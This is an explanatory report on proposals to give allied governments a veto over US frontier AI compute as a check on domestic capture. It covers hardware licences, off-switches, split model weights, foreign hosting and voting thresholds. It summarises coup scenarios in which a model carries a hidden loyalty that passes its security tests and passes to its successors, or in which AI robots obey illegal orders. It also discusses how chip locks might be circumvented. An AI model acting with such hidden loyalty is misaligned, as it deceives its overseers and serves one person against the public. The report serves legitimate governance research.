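# Giving Allied Governments a Veto over Another Country's Frontier AI Compute

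## What an allied veto would be and what it is meant to prevent

An allied veto over frontier AI compute is a proposed arrangement that would let friendly governments stop another country's largest AI computing clusters from running. In practice that country is the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, and the veto would belong to governments that already have defence treaties with it, such as Britain, Japan or Germany. States have long made similar agreements to protect themselves from each other. The allied veto is also meant to serve a more unusual purpose, protecting a country and everyone its power reaches from its own leader if he captures the institutions meant to restrain him and uses the country's AI systems for his own ends.

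Compute means processing power, and frontier compute is the large clusters of specialised chips that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Of the inputs to an AI system, chips are the easiest for a government to control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should treat chips like enriched uranium because they are physical objects, while algorithms and data are intangible. Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the chip supply chain is also very narrow. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips depend on a single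 company.

A keyholder is a government that must approve the use of a cluster or can halt it. Its key could be an operating licence, a signed permission carried by the chips that expires after a set time. Without a new one, the chips stop or slow down. The key could also be an off-switch, which leaves the chips running until a keyholder acts. The choice would matter a good deal in a crisis, because a frightened or undecided government tends to do nothing. Licensed chips would then stop or slow down when their permission expired, while chips with an off-switch would keep running.

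### A seizure of power that needs few people

Domestic capture means control of a state's institutions by a leader or faction who uses them to escape lawful limits. The main protection against it has long been that nobody can rule alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and a workforce, and any of these people can refuse an order, leak it, resign or go on strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this protection. Once AI systems can do these people's jobs, a plotter no longer needs their cooperation, because a developer can build a system to obey one person and every copy of it will obey in the same way.

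Forethought describes several routes. A head of state could press for military or government AI that puts his orders first. In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Someone inside an AI company could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes its security tests and then builds the same loyalty into its successors. Or a handful of executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for planning, propaganda, hacking and weapons design. Forethought roughly estimates that a company with such exclusive access could afford to run millions or billions of copies if AI systems by 2030 use computation as efficiently as the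 human brain.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. The routes that rely on loyal AI also assume that armies and ministries have handed real work over to it.

A veto on frontier compute would help most against exclusive access, because millions of copies of a model need data centres to run, and a keyholder who can stop the data centres can stop the copies. It would help less against drones and robots that carry their own processors and are already in service. It would be nearly useless by itself against a hidden loyalty, since a keyholder who sees a normal-looking model has no reason to refuse.

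### Why put a key abroad

The coup report mainly recommends measures that AI developers and national governments would adopt at home. These include rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, stronger legislative oversight, and military AI from more than one supplier. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it thinks some would survive and that a leader who sees no clear opening may never try.

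An allied veto is meant to place a check outside a captured government's control. Such a government can dismiss a regulator, prosecute the head of an AI company, intimidate a judge or cut an inspectorate's funding, and then fill any vacancy with somebody more pliable. But it cannot dismiss the cabinet in Ottawa or Tokyo, which answers to other voters and courts. Foreign governments would also have their own interest in preventing a capture. Forethought argues that if AI gave one country extreme dominance over the rest, the people who captured that country could go on to take control of the others.

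A captured government can still threaten the foreign cabinet that holds the key. It can impose tariffs or signal that it will no longer honour a defence guarantee, and the most likely keyholders depend heavily on American protection. This is a serious objection that institutional design does not resolve. But a threatened cabinet still holds the key and can refuse if it is willing to accept the consequences, which a regulator who has been dismissed can no longer do.

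A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives two further reasons for trusting a group of democracies over a single one. The note is about a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. First, each member worries that the others will disempower it, and so insists on checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

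Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders has a one-in-ten chance of harbouring such ambitions. The median leader would have them only if at least five of the nine did, and the chance of that is about one in 1,100. This calculation assumes that the nine chances are independent. There is good reason to doubt that, since political movements spread across borders and a captured superpower could help its sympathisers abroad. The median leader also matters only if the group decides by majority. If any one keyholder can stop the compute alone, the outcome depends on whether the boldest would do it, and whether the most reckless would do it for a bad reason.

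### How the idea developed

The mechanism predates its proposed use between governments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described a research direction called "shareable execution control", in which two institutes, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology, would give each other some direct control over how their systems were used. The simplest version is a computer that will not run a program until several people have entered their passwords. The aim was to keep laboratories from racing each other.

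Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to AI chips. Under what they called multiparty control, a chip would start processing a workload only after every party had signed it cryptographically, using a secret key to produce a signature the chip can check. They compared this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, security systems that take more than one authorised person to unlock. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They named government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders of the control rights, but not allied governments. Their main objection, which still applies to every later version, was that a veto spreads power by keeping any one actor from going ahead alone, but also gives a great deal of power to each party that holds one, and those parties can block the progress they were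 supposed to safeguard.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, made the veto an instrument between states. Their paper concerns AI chips with an additional processor that can verify what the chip does or enforce rules on it. They feared that one country's lead in AI might keep reinforcing itself until other countries lost their security. One remedy they listed was a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute through some kind of operating licence. A more targeted version would cover only novel training runs at the frontier or scaled-up deployments, but they judged it difficult to implement. They did not expect the blocs to use the veto regularly. Its value would lie in bargaining, because countries that had fallen behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.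 They did not set out to prevent domestic capture, though withholding a licence stops a chip whatever the keyholder's reason.

Aarne and Petrie also worry about abuse. As one safeguard, they suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that shutting it down would take a consensus among them. This would protect a country from harassment by its rivals, but it is the opposite of a veto and would be useless against capture, because a captured government would issue its own licences.

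The proposal closest to a full allied veto is "Intelsat for AGI", set out in a 2026 Forethought note and named after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Nine founding members (the Five Eyes intelligence partners and four countries essential to the chip industry) would set up a joint project with a de facto or formal monopoly on developing AGI. The United States would have a bare majority of the votes. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to off-switches for them. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founding members so that none could decrypt the model alone.

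The stated purpose of both devices is to guard against American defection. Forethought gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. If its allies threw the switches and the weights were split into pieces, the United States would control little more than the buildings.

Defection and domestic capture overlap, but they are different events. A lawful and popular American government might take over the data centres for national advantage, which would harm its partners immediately. A president who seized power at home but kept every promise to the allies would give them much less reason to act. Forethought is concerned with both cases, since it counts limiting the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship among the project's main benefits. It is unclear how the off-switches would work in the harder case of domestic capture. The note's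 plain-English draft treaty covers votes, shares and the location of data centres, but it has no clause on the off-switches, which leaves open who may use them, on what evidence and after what procedure.

A more sweeping design would gather most frontier compute into a small number of sites under an international organisation. Member states would hold remote off-switches that a large minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could trigger together. This threshold would prevent a majority from shielding a dangerous project and a single hostile government from shutting everything down. As a last resort, states with the means could attack the sites, which the organisation would deliberately place far from cities. These safeguards are meant to guard against the organisation itself and any state that might misuse the compute, not only the United States.

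### Votes and access are weaker than a veto

Allies can have a say in an AI project without being able to stop it. Under the Intelsat plan, for instance, they would vote on constraints on the principles that developers train into the model. Forethought suggests that these constraints should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Such a vote is useful against capture, and may be more useful than an off-switch against hidden loyalties. But it only helps while the strongest member respects the result, and the off-switch is meant for when that member no longer does.

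Possessing a model is different from holding a veto over its use. In Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train a frontier model on a jointly acquired cluster and share the results, possibly by giving participating states the weights. An ally with its own copy has its own capability, and it makes exclusive access harder for anyone else to achieve, as the coup report recommends. But it still could not stop Washington from running another copy. An ally that only buys access to a model from an American company is in a weaker position, because the company can end that access.

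### Where the idea stands

As of October 2026, no government appears to have adopted or publicly proposed an allied veto over frontier compute. The United States instead offers its partners access to American AI technology. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American policy centred on AI exports. The policy includes new financing through bodies such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank, and a programme to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies into the American AI "stack".

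The US-led coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, has about two dozen members and is non-binding. Any pressure it involves comes from Washington. An August 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, said the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not stay in the American coalition if they also joined China's rival one. An administration that uses membership as leverage over its partners is far from giving them a veto over American compute.

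The research is also at an early stage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the literature and judged that international compute proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and that the hardware treaties would most need is among the least mature. Aarne and Petrie describe their balance-of-power guarantees as radical and speculative. Forethought presents its note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and the author, who does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The same goes for most of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), to which the note belongs. The series' core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest, which is a concession to American reluctance.

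Forethought suggests that an American government might agree even to that in order to share costs, draw on foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, or because allies threatened, for example, to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need. It admits that such threats look far-fetched today but expects them to look less so if governments come to believe that AGI is close. The coup report offers a different argument, which is better suited to the problem of capture. Leaders who do not yet know who will be in a position to seize power have reason to accept limits on everyone, including themselves. This favours an early agreement, since a leader who already expects to control the machines would no longer have that reason.

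## How a foreign government's key could bind a data centre

A keyholder in Tokyo or London would have to control machines in an American data centre guarded and run by Americans. After a domestic capture, those guards and engineers may be taking orders from the people the keyholder wants to stop. Most designs therefore put the lock inside the chips, using digital signatures, secure processors and remote attestation, all of which already exist in some form.

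### What a chip can check

To sign messages digitally, a person or office first generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. A formula combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and came from the holder of the private key. If a single digit of the message changes, the check fails. This suits a veto because the chip only has to hold the public key, so a thief cannot extract the private key from it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes wiring the public key permanently into the chip's circuits so that the owner cannot change it.

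*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small secure computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to everything that passes in or out. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

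Remote attestation is a signed report from such a processor. The processor records what the AI chip is running in a short message and signs it with a private key unique to that device, so an office on another continent can check it. The report can leave a lot out. For example, it could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without giving the exact figure.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their attestation system cannot verify who really benefits from a computation, a limit that matters a great deal for domestic capture. The same model on the same chips could be used to draft hospital rotas or to plan the arrest of judges, and the signed report might look identical. A keyholder can therefore learn roughly what the chips are doing, but needs newspapers, diplomats and spies to find out who is giving the orders.

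### One licence from request to expiry

Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches describes a licence cycle. It proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a basic operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. Each block also has a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a new chip can do nothing useful when it is first switched on.

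The operator needs a licence to get it working. Each block generates a nonce, a long random number used only once. The operator collects these numbers and sends them to whoever holds the private key, over the internet or, if the connection is down, on a hand-carried storage device. Under an allied veto, the operator would be an American company or agency, and the request would go to a foreign government office. The office might also ask for other information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which chips periodically send in certificates of the work they have done, and lose some of their functions if no confirmation comes back in time.

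If the keyholder approves, it signs the random number and returns the result as the licence. The block then checks the signature against the public key in its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the random number it has just issued, so that the operator cannot reuse an old licence. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Where several governments hold keys, the chips could require a signature from each of them or from an agreed number of them.

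From then on the allowance falls by one with every operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. The chip's other circuits depend on that logic, so the whole computation goes wrong. This destroys nothing, and a new licence restores the chip. Other versions slow the chip instead. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the work of 1,000.

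A licence can therefore run out after a set amount of computing or a set period of time. Petrie's blocks count operations, so the keyholder approves a quantity of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the same principle to give each chip a finite computing budget, which would force the developer of a very large model to request more. Other designs put a clock in the device, and the keyholder approves a period of time. A clock is the better fit for domestic capture, because the allies are worried about who will be in charge next month, however much computing the chips have done by then.

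Allies would have to hold the private keys that sign the licences, along with the machines that use them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sketched an early version of the idea in which a regulator renewed the licences and the chip producer administered them. That arrangement would be a serious flaw in an allied veto, because the leading chip designers are American and a captured US government could order them to issue licences. Allies would also need to keep backups of the keys in several places, as Petrie recommends, since losing every signing key would permanently disable the chips. They would also have to guard against theft, because a thief with the keys could issue licences at will.

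### Whether silence stops the machines

Expiring licences are one of four ways to give an ally leverage over American compute. The table compares what happens under each when the keyholder refuses and when it does not respond.

| Design | What a refusal stops | What it leaves running | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | All licensed chips, once the current licence runs out | Licensed chips until that date; chips without the lock | Allies, to keep the chips going |
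| Off-switch | Whatever the switch controls, at once | Everything, until somebody uses the switch | Allies, to stop the chips |
| Split model weights | The protected model | The chips and every other model | Allies, to make the model usable |
| Clusters on allied soil | Clusters in the host country | Clusters everywhere else | The host, to stop its own clusters |

Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, since the owner cannot supply the signature needed to renew it. They explain that a "stop" message from abroad would not work, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and can keep the message out. Petrie's "embedded off-switch" is an operating licence in the sense used here, because the chips stop unless somebody approves.

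A true off-switch needs something that the keyholder can reach without the owner's help. This could be equipment on the keyholder's own territory, such as a building's power supply or a signing computer that renews every licence automatically until an official turns it off.

The second of these is hard to avoid in practice. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. No minister could consider them individually, so a computer would have to sign them. If that computer keeps signing until an official intervenes, the allies have an off-switch, even though every chip is built to stop without approval.

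Allies could restore the stricter rule by putting an expiry date on the signing computer's authority. The cabinet might have to renew it every month, for example. If the cabinet did not, the computer would stop signing and the chips would then stop working. This puts the decision at a level where people can make it, but a strike, a cyberattack or a change of government in the keyholder's capital could also halt American data centres by accident. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the questions that nobody designing these systems has settled.

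The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for engineers to repair a broken connection. But a captured government can carry on until its current licence expires, even after its allies refuse to renew it. A three-month licence would have about six weeks left on average if power were seized at a random moment, but plotters would have good reason to act just after a renewal, when almost all three months remain.

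### Rules that expire every three months

Aarne and Petrie propose a scheme that needs far fewer signatures. The guarantee processor holds a set of rules about which computations the chip may perform, and one signed version of the rules works for every device. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, controls the rules. The manufacturer installs the approvers' public keys when it assembles the device, and the device accepts a new version of the rules only if every approver has signed it.

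Each version has an expiry date. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months, though the earliest versions might last only one month so that engineers can correct mistakes quickly. If the device's internal clock reaches the expiry date before a new version arrives, the device either locks or falls back on a much more restrictive "baseline" set of rules.

An ally's veto over computing depends on the rules having an expiry date. If the rules lasted for ever, an ally that refused to sign a new version would only keep the old one in force, so it could block changes to the rules but not computing itself. Once the rules expire, the same refusal eventually locks the machines. Aarne and Petrie are wary of this because one approver could hold the whole system hostage, and their basic version lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules. They also consider keeping the full veto,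 on the grounds that frontier AI could affect everyone's survival and should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties.

If changes to the rules required unanimity, a captured American government could not loosen them without its allies' signatures. But the United States would presumably be an approver too, so its allies could not tighten the rules without it. They could only let the rules expire, which would disable the chips. If the allies' own chips were in the same system, those would be disabled too. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could then withhold its signature and disable everyone else's. An allied veto would be safer for the allies if it covered only American chips, but it would then be much harder to persuade an American government to accept it.

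The baseline rules are meant to limit the approvers' power over ordinary users. Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. A device might always permit small clusters if it could confirm that they were small and had only a narrow connection to the outside world. It might also permit jobs that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place.

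This has two difficulties. First, the approvers cannot easily force a change to the baseline rules later, so a mistake in them could be permanent, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early devices could have such rules at all. Second, according to Petrie and colleagues, people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after they have approved it. In a domestic capture, the new rulers might want to use a model that has permanent approval.

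### Vetoing everything is simpler than vetoing one training run

A veto over all compute sounds extreme. A narrower one, allowing allies to block only the training of a new and more powerful model, would be easier to defend politically but harder to enforce technically. A chip can enforce a general licence by checking a signature and keeping a count, but enforcing a ban on dangerous training runs would require it to detect such a run.

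Aarne and Petrie explain why this is so difficult. Somebody would have to write a program to identify dangerous computations from technical information available to the chip. The program would have to apply to new methods that developers do not yet fully understand. The harm also often comes from what people do with the results rather than from the computation itself. Finally, a large AI system can consist of several separate networks, and a chip working on one of them has no straightforward way to detect the others.

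People could make the judgement instead of the chip. Under the multiparty control described earlier, keyholders would have to sign each large job before it started. They would need sensitive information to understand the job.

A veto on training has a more basic weakness as a safeguard against domestic capture. A leader who already has a sufficiently capable model does not need to train another, only enough chips to run many copies of it. A veto over all compute would restrict his use of those chips, while a veto that covers only training would not.

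The veto would also affect everything else that runs on the chips. If hospitals, banks and the allies' own companies depended on them, a refusal would hurt them within days, so an ally might never dare to refuse. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest separating the chips used for AI research from those that provide services to the public. The veto would cover the research chips, while the service chips would run under baseline rules that permit most ordinary uses but prevent research. A refusal would then halt work on the next model but leave current models available to the public.

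This makes a refusal much less disruptive and so more credible, but it gives much less protection against capture, because copies of a model that write propaganda, sift through intercepted messages or do the jobs of dismissed officials are providing a service and would run on service chips. One way to narrow the gap is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, in which the devices run a powerful model only with certain safeguards in place, which could include a refusal to help with a coup. The added protection would then depend on those safeguards working, although the veto is supposed to be a backup for safeguards of this kind.

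The two kinds of chip are also getting harder to tell apart. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that running models appears to take a growing share of computing, and counts some of that work as research. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a chip running a model may well be helping to develop the next one.

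### Splitting a model among several governments

The third design restricts access to the model rather than the chips. A developer can encrypt the model's weights and divide the decryption key among several governments. In the simplest method, if the key is a number K, one government receives a random number R and another receives K − R. Neither number reveals anything about K by itself, but their sum is K. With more random numbers, the same method works for any number of governments, and all of them must take part to rebuild the key. Other methods allow a smaller group to rebuild it.

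A government can prevent a model from being decrypted by withholding its part of the key. But once every government has supplied its part and the weights are decrypted on a computer in Virginia, whoever controls that computer can keep a copy. Splitting a key therefore gives allies a veto over the first use of a model, but not over its continued use. For that, they need hardware that keeps the weights encrypted whenever they leave the chip and requires the allies' parts of the key again at regular intervals.

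*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes splitting a model between participants so that a full set of weights never exists in one place. Different participants hold successive sections of the model and pass intermediate results from one to the next, both in training and in use. Somebody could still gather the sections one by one over several months, so to prevent this, the system regularly changes them in a way that cancels out. In the simplest case, two neighbouring sections multiply their input first by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. The system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces A with TA and B with BT⁻¹. Because BT⁻¹TA = BA, the model gives the same answers, but a copy of A taken in January no longer works with a copy of B taken in June.

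This work is meant to let volunteers who train a model together earn money from its use, which they could not do if any one of them could take the weights. If governments used the same structure, it would give allies a continuous veto, because every answer would have to pass through machines in their countries and the model would stop answering if those machines stopped. The model would presumably run more slowly, because data would have to cross borders for each step of an answer.

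Splitting a model's weights, even perfectly, protects only that model. The chips can still run an older model or train a replacement. A captured government with enough chips and enough willing engineers would be delayed but would keep its capability. This may be why the Intelsat plan pairs split weights with off-switches for the data centres.

### What a host country can do

The simplest way to give a foreign government a key is to put the data centre on its territory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews ways of enforcing international AI agreements and concludes that even if every subtler control leaves doubt, shutting down a whole facility still works, because the operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. The paper covers technical feasibility and leaves aside questions of sovereignty, which are decisive in a domestic capture. If the US government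 were captured, it would control the power switch of a data centre in Texas, but Canadian police could reach the switch of one in Ontario.

In a paper published in August 2026, Brookings describes the resulting leverage as a risk to the United States of building frontier data centres abroad. It warns Washington that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on such sites, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions, and could use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. This leverage would be hard to undo because data centres are so expensive to move. The designer of an allied veto would be trying to create this leverage, and the claim that it could arise is more convincing coming from a sceptical source.

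A host country also has milder options than cutting the power. Brookings notes that data centres are subject to local law, and that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A court in the host country might order an operator to suspend one customer while the rest of the data centre keeps running. Chips with a general lock cannot single out one customer in this way.

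A service that answers users in real time benefits from being near them, so much of the computing for American users will tend to stay in America. Training is far less tied to a location, so a plan to put clusters on allied soil would most naturally put training there. The plan would then face the same objection as a veto on research chips, because the machines running existing models would remain in America.

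The effect of a shutdown also depends on the share of compute abroad. If every foreign host in the Intelsat plan shut down its clusters at once, a captured government would still have the American half of the project's data centres, which could be more than enough to run one model on a very large scale. A single host could shut down even less, since it controls only the data centres on its own territory. Foreign hosting can make a capture slower and more expensive, but it cannot cut off a government's compute unless nearly all of it is abroad.

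Foreign sites can be exposed to military attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings points out that a few vulnerable parts, such as cooling systems or transformers, can take a large cluster offline. A veto would also require data centres in democracies with a stake in preserving American elections. The agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 were instead with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have cheap energy and capital but are not such democracies.

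### How much of this exists

Governments could host data centres now, but hardware locks for chips are much further away. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Hardware off-switches of the kind Petrie describes "require R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Attestation strong enough to withstand a state that possesses the chips is in the same category. Ansari rates joint approval of training runs by several parties as "speculative", with no prototype and no settled way to manage the keys or choose the signatories. Researchers have suggested dividing the power to disable chips among several countries, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

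Some of the parts are already on sale. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 chip has secret keys fused into it at the factory, starts up only with signed software and can produce signed reports about itself. These features protect cloud customers from one another. Ansari also says the protection does not yet extend across many chips at once, which would rule out using it for a frontier training run. But the source for this is an April 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues, who expected Nvidia to add the feature in its next generation of chips.

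Security specialists still regard much of this as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important tasks in AI security, drawing on interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society. Hardware that protects weights and data while a model is running came fourth. A tamper-proof module for storing weights, which would make split weights far more useful, came eighth.

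Each of Petrie's security blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The harder problem is making them strong enough to resist attack. Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars to spend, and treats defending against a state that openly tries to unlock its own chips as a more ambitious goal. An allied veto would have to meet that goal from the start, because its opponent would be the government of the country where the chips are located, which is probably also the country where they were designed.

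Allies would worry that an American design contained a hidden way around the lock, and Americans would worry that a foreign one contained a hidden way to shut down their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want those enclosures to be strong. They do not think this would work for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw there could let one side restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. The processor would need a design that both sides had examined line by line.

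Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one device in every thousand very thoroughly. If somebody had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. For a batch of 100, the chance would be less than 10 per cent, so this check on its own is good at detecting fraud on the scale of a large cluster but not a small one.

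Ansari argues that the locks need not be perfect as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with nuclear safeguards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise think that access for inspectors can often make up for immature technology. This is sound for a treaty between rivals who both want it to survive, but less reassuring in a domestic capture, because a new regime might expel the inspectors in its first week. This would clearly warn the allies, but they would then have to rely on whatever physical strength the locks had.

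Petrie has also proposed a lock that uses the security features of existing chips and needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. He regards it as the option that could be ready soonest but says it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart thought one type of secure processor could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with built-in locks, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to be in use. A programme that began in October 2026 would therefore finish between the spring of 2032 and the autumn of 2034. Until then, a captured government could use the older, unlocked chips it already had.

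## How many allies must agree, and how one can hold out for a price

Even an unbreakable lock on compute needs a rule for whose approval opens it. Suppose the United States needs a monthly licence from five allies to run its frontier clusters. If any one of the five can withhold the licence, a captured government has to persuade or frighten all of them. But a lawful government also has to satisfy all of them, including one that has just lost a trade dispute with Washington. If it takes two or three refusals to block the licence, either government can get it more easily.

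### One refusal or two

Let p be the chance that an ally refuses an abusive request, and q the chance that it refuses a lawful one, by mistake or for its own ends. If n allies decide independently, they all approve an abusive request with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one refuses it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Likewise, at least one refuses a lawful request with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured p or q for a veto like this, so these numbers are only illustrative. If each of five allies has a 30 per cent chance of vetoing an abusive request (p = 0.30) and a 2 per cent chance of vetoing a lawful one (q = 0.02), together they stop 83.2 per cent of abusive requests, although each alone would let most of them through. They also block 9.6 per cent of lawful requests.

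If k of n allies must approve a request, n − k + 1 refusals block it. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but that many refusals still leave k approvals, enough to approve the request.) If four of the five allies must approve, two refusals are needed. The probability of at least two refusals is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴, which subtracts the probabilities of no refusals and exactly one. Under this rule, the allies stop 47.2 per cent of abusive requests and block only 0.38 per cent of lawful ones.

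All of this assumes that the allies decide independently, which is doubtful when they depend on the same country for their defence. If the United States can make all five sign together half the time, and they decide freely the other half, the chance of stopping an abusive request under the one-refusal rule falls from 83.2 to 41.6 per cent. Adding more keyholders would help little, since even a hundred could not raise that chance above 50 per cent.

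| Refusals needed, out of five | Abusive request stopped | Same, if all five give in together half the time | Lawful request blocked | At least one wrongful block in 12 monthly requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83.2% | 41.6% | 9.6% | 70% |
| Two | 47.2% | 23.6% | 0.38% | 4.5% |
| Three | 16.3% | 8.2% | 0.008% | 0.09% |

Monthly licences probably can't use the one-refusal rule. The last column shows that allies would wrongly shut down American data centres in seven years out of ten, which no American government would accept. If two refusals were required, a wrongful shutdown would happen about once in 22 years.

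A captured government also needs the allies to sign again every month. If the allies decided afresh each time, the two-refusal rule would have an 85 per cent chance of stopping it at least once in three months. But an ally that has already signed for a usurper will find it awkward to explain a refusal a month later, so the real probability is likely to be much lower.

Allies may also rely on one another to refuse. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, refused to let Ukraine's talks on joining the European Union advance. According to The Irish Times' *Breakthrough on EU's €90bn Kyiv loan gives Zelenskiy a 'great day'* (2026), this spared other sceptical governments, such as those in Paris and Berlin, from having to object themselves. In a domestic capture, each ally might likewise leave the dangerous refusal to another, which becomes easier as the number of allies grows. If going from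 five allies to ten halved each one's chance of refusing an abusive request but left q unchanged, the group would stop slightly fewer abusive requests than before (80.3 per cent) and block nearly twice as many lawful ones (18.3 per cent).

### Counting votes among nine founders

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project with nine founding members uses more than one way of counting votes. Each founding government has one vote on access to the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them, or six, must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights.

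A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which enforces such a threshold mathematically. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a fifth-degree curve. The developer picks a random fifth-degree curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the decryption key, then gives each founder a different point elsewhere on it. Any six founders can use their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five founders cannot recover the key, because curves through their five points can cross the axis at any height.

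The United States supplies one of the six points itself, so it needs five of its eight allies to agree, and four refusals are enough to block a request. If p is still 0.30, the chance of a block is 19.4 per cent. Each ally's chance of refusing would have to double to 60 per cent to bring that figure back to about 83 per cent. Wrongful blocks would fall to about one request in 95,000. Six allies could also decrypt the model without the United States, which would be useful if a usurper held Washington, but American negotiators would presumably object.

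The main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders for major decisions, which include limits on whom the AI may be loyal to and changes to the treaty. The draft treaty in the appendix drops the requirement for two-thirds of the founders. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies get no votes. The United States has 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders have 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing have 10 per cent, and new members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left their shares out, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to remove its allies' rights. If the companies' shares stayed in the total, the United States would need almost 15 percentage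 points of the vote from other countries. Forethought does not specify which method applies.

It also leaves open whether the founders would have nine separate off-switches or one that several of them must operate together. With p again at 0.30, the chance that the allies would stop the data centres in a capture is 94.2 per cent if any one of the eight can do so alone, but about one in 15,000 if all eight must act together. The draft treaty classes enforcement as a major decision. If using an off-switch counts as enforcement, it would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block it with its 52 per cent.

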